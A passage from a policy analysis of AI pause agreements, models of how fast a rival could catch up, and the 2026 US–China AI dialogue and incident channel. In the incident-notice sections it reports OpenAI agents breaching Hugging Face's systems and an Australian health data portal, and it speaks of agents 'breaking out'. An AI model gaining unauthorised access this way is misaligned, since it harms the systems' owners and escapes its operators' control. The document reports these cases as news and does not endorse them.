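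The finding that the window shrinks holds despite nearly all of this. It follows from a fixed gap and growing research capacity, whatever the payoffs, and it appears in every variation Gan tries that has a window at all. The same is true of the finding that cheaper monitoring and faster restarts prolong an agreement. The specific dates, such as month 18.9, are much less reliable, and a negotiator shouldn't plan around them.

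### Whether limiting chip growth would stop the clock

If neither country added chips during the pause, the follower's research capacity would stay constant. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the follower would need about 15 months to catch the leader whenever it started. If chips instead doubled every six months throughout Plan A's five-year pause, each country's stock would grow about a thousandfold, and by the end the follower would need little more than a month to catch up.

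Plan A falls between these cases. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo described a cap-and-trade scheme for computing power that would limit growth to one doubling a year. If chips doubled at that rate, Gan's model gives a catch-up time of 13.3 months at the start of the pause. If we extend the equation, the catch-up time would fall below 6.89 months around month 42. That is more than twice as long as in the main example, but a year and a half short of five years.

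According to the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project would let the chip supply grow because its plan tries to get most progress from more chips. It would hold algorithms back, since a better algorithm could spread to a hidden project. One commenter there would instead have governments restrict chips heavily while algorithms keep improving, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years. But if algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, perhaps through safety research or work on small hidden clusters, a frozen stock of chips could do almost as much extra research as a stock that grew fourfold a year, the rate Gan assumes.

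Open research might also shorten the window by helping the follower learn from the leader. Doubling the rate of diffusion in Gan's equation would cut the initial catch-up time from 12 months to about nine. Publishing everything could still be worthwhile because it would also make secret work harder to explain, a benefit the model doesn't include.

Limiting growth matters less if inspectors control the chips. Gan assumes that a cheating follower can run its whole research programme in secret, which would be difficult if 98.5% of its chips were in audited buildings. If it could use only the hidden 1.5%, its research would run at about 12% of the speed Gan assumes. If the hidden stock stayed the same size and diffusion continued as before, the follower would need about 33 months to catch up, and growth in the audited stock would make no difference.

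A government could still expel the inspectors and openly use all its chips for research. Its rival would know at once, so it would lose none of its response window to detection. After two years of Gan's pause, the rival would have 5.74 months to restart its own research, and that time would shrink with each further doubling of the chips.

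## The US–China dialogue of 2026

By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed on a series of talks about AI and a channel for warning each other about accidents. These steps are much smaller than Plan A, which would have inspectors from each country auditing the other's data centres from 2029.

### From Geneva to Washington

The first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that American officials wanted to discuss AI escaping human control, but the Chinese delegation treated this as an academic worry and turned to export controls. The delegations were also mismatched, with Washington sending technical experts and Beijing sending political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Even so, the two governments agreed in Peru that November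 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) describes a shared worry that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI.

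Officials planned a first session for mid-September (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). A week before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, that session looked very unlikely to happen. In New York on 20 September, economic officials from the two countries did discuss an AI channel (eNCA, 2026, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the risks under discussion included uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups (Arab48, 2026, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"*).

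### Written commitments and officials' remarks

The September summit produced the only AI commitments that both governments have put in writing. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". China's version is nearly identical but calls the technology AI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks aren't specifically about systems smarter than people. These passages mention neither automated research nor the speed of AI progress.

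| Date (2026) | What was announced | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| May | a formal dialogue on AI governance | China's public confirmation |
| 25–26 September | the dialogue and the incident channel | written statements from both governments |
| 10 November | an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release | Bessent, in a prepared speech |
| 19 November | closer communication on AI safety risks, with AI always under human control | Xi, in China's written account of the meeting |
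| 20 November | human involvement in major military operations | Bessent, on television |
| 20 November | "joint guardrails" | Trump, at a press conference |

The testing exchange is the item most relevant to the pace of AI progress. Bessent said he expected it to form part of the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a government could explain how it tests models without revealing how good its latest model is or when the next one will arrive. The two sides could start to measure each other's progress if they used the same tests and exchanged dated results, but Bessent did not say he expected this.

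The November understanding on military AI is oral. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent first told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The second version covers much less. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike, and notes that China's account of the meeting names no limits on military systems. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, found the understanding in no written statement from the talks. Even a strict version would not limit AI research, because a state could keep people in charge of every weapon while its agents developed better AI at any speed.

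Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but Trump also rejects any rule that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

By 3 December there was apparently no public report of a separate AI dialogue session in November. The two presidents were due to meet within days for the fourth time that year. Military contacts had advanced further. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2–3 November and another on encounters at sea in Shanghai on 18–20 November. A planned memorandum on preventing military accidents was moving slowly because American officials disagreed about it. The AI channel still lacked basics such as a published list of who would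 staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### What an incident notice would reveal

Experts disagree about what would trigger a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's test if the victim were in the other country, but might not meet Chan's.

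A notice could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In July, Hugging Face announced that an unidentified intruder had breached its systems, and five days passed before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have spent those days preparing to respond to what it believed was an American attack. Such a case is plausible, since Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. But a channel would have saved a day at most, because OpenAI discovered its agents' role so late.

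A rival that feared a sudden jump in capability would learn much less from the same notice.

| What the rival needs to know | What it could learn from a notice about the July breach |
|---|---|
| How much of the research agents do | only that agents were taking part in an evaluation |
| How long each new generation of models takes | nothing |
| How far internal models are ahead of released ones | that an unreleased model exists, and some of its hacking skills |
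| How much computing goes to research | at most, how many agents took part |
| Whether progress is speeding up | nothing |

Counting notices over time wouldn't help much either. If a company ran ten times as many research agents and made each one ten times less likely to break out, the expected number of incidents would stay the same. A careful developer could go through a takeoff without sending any notices, and a careless one could send several even if its research was slow. Anthropic's faster progress after October 2025 was not an incident by any of these definitions, so Washington would have had no reason to report it.

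### The American wish to keep a lead

Senior American officials doubted in September that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement with China, and Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*. Their doubts are well founded for a ban on AI research or a cap on the computing power used for it, because the tools for checking either are immature. But these doubts are a weaker reason to refuse talks about definitions and testing methods, since such talks would not commit either side to a limit.

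The wish to stay ahead is probably the bigger obstacle. Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and told reporters after the September summit that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to stay at the frontier. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, has similarly argued that nobody can "do safety from second place".

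But a lead measured in months gives little security if the follower's pace can change. Suppose China's best AI matches what America had $L$ months ago, and China then starts to improve its AI $s$ times as fast as America does. It draws level after

$$\frac{L}{s-1}$$

months. At 1.9 times the American pace, METR's central estimate for Anthropic's speed-up, a 12-month lead would last just over 13 months. Outsiders took about a year to learn of Anthropic's speed-up. After a year at that pace, China would have closed 10.8 months of the gap. If the true lead were the eight months that IFP estimates, China would already be ahead.

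Washington therefore has a selfish reason to ask about pace. Leaders of China's top laboratories have complained that they lack computing power, which may make such a speed-up hard for Chinese companies to achieve. But some Americans wonder whether China's emphasis on practical applications hides a secret programme to build more general AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who described that suspicion to the Los Angeles Times in the spring, pointed to Chinese companies' shortage of money as well as chips. The newspaper reported that most insiders take China's stated priorities at face value.

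### Chinese suspicion that limits are a trap

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally" view an American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". This view is reasonable from Beijing's side, because if both countries accepted the same limit on progress, the one behind would stay behind. A limit that let China catch up first would avoid that problem, but Trump has promised to prevent China from catching up.

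Chinese state media and commentators have been more confident in this suspicion. According to Asia Times (2026), they claimed that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected American controls on Chinese AI to tighten. The controls did tighten three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, the state-run newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

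The chip controls also make disclosure riskier for China. A truthful report of how much computing power its companies use for research would help Washington judge which controls were working and where to tighten them. Chinese officials could reasonably keep that figure secret even if it revealed no training methods.

Americans have suspicions of their own about China's motives. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, warned in September against assuming that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, particularly while it thinks it is behind. Some in Washington also believe that China used its weaker position to win better terms when it joined the World Trade Organization, and could do so again.

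Chinese concern about AI seems to be growing. Xi mentioned loss of control over AI in a high-profile speech in July, and in September China's spy chief warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party rule. An American official said the warning reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, observes that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

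### Shared terms and guidelines

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing research institute, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on graded responses to them. In July, when Reuters first reported the planned talks, Triolo also expected the governments to start with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

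A graded system would suit automated research because a government could respond to a gradual change before it became an emergency. For example, a rise in the share of work that AI agents lead might trigger more frequent reports, while a doubling in the pace of progress might trigger an urgent meeting.

IFP addresses the pace of progress most directly. It recommends that Washington use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for managing the risks of rapid capability growth, and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. It also proposes a US consortium of government and industry to build hardware for testing verification tools, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. IFP presents these steps as a way to keep options open. Neither government would have to accept a limit now, so American officials could support the work even if they doubt that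 today's tools are good enough.

### What a first exchange could contain

Experts who spoke to VOA before the Shenzhen summit had modest hopes for a first exchange. They suggested recent incidents, safety practices and each side's assessment of the risks. Neither government has published a plan for discussing automated research, so the following items are inferences from what companies already report and what a worried rival would need:

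- **A common scale.** The two governments could adapt Anthropic's six levels of automation and agree on how to count work at each level. This would reveal no company's methods.
- **Answers in broad bands.** Each could state whether its leading developer takes more than a year, six to twelve months, three to six, or less than three to produce a new generation of models. It could do the same for the gap between internal and released models.
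- **A shared test.** Testers from both countries could evaluate the same openly available model and compare results, without either side handing over anything secret.
- **Notice of a change.** A government could promise to tell the other within two weeks if a developer moved to a faster band.

One choice among four bands carries two bits of information, so four such answers each quarter would contain too little to reveal a training method. A rival could still learn from them that the other side was getting further ahead. The leader might refuse to answer for that reason, and a follower might not want to admit how slow its research was.

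At first, neither side could properly check the other's answers. Released models would provide a partial test, because a government that reported more than a year between model generations would struggle to explain three much better models from the same developer within nine months. The test would not work for a developer that kept its best models secret.

Both governments would also have to obtain the information before they could exchange it. Triolo says that even an incident channel requires domestic rules for companies to report serious incidents, an agreed threshold for telling the other country, and probably dedicated technical staff. Reports on the pace of research would require more than that. Without new legislation or emergency powers, American negotiators could offer only the figures that companies chose to give them.
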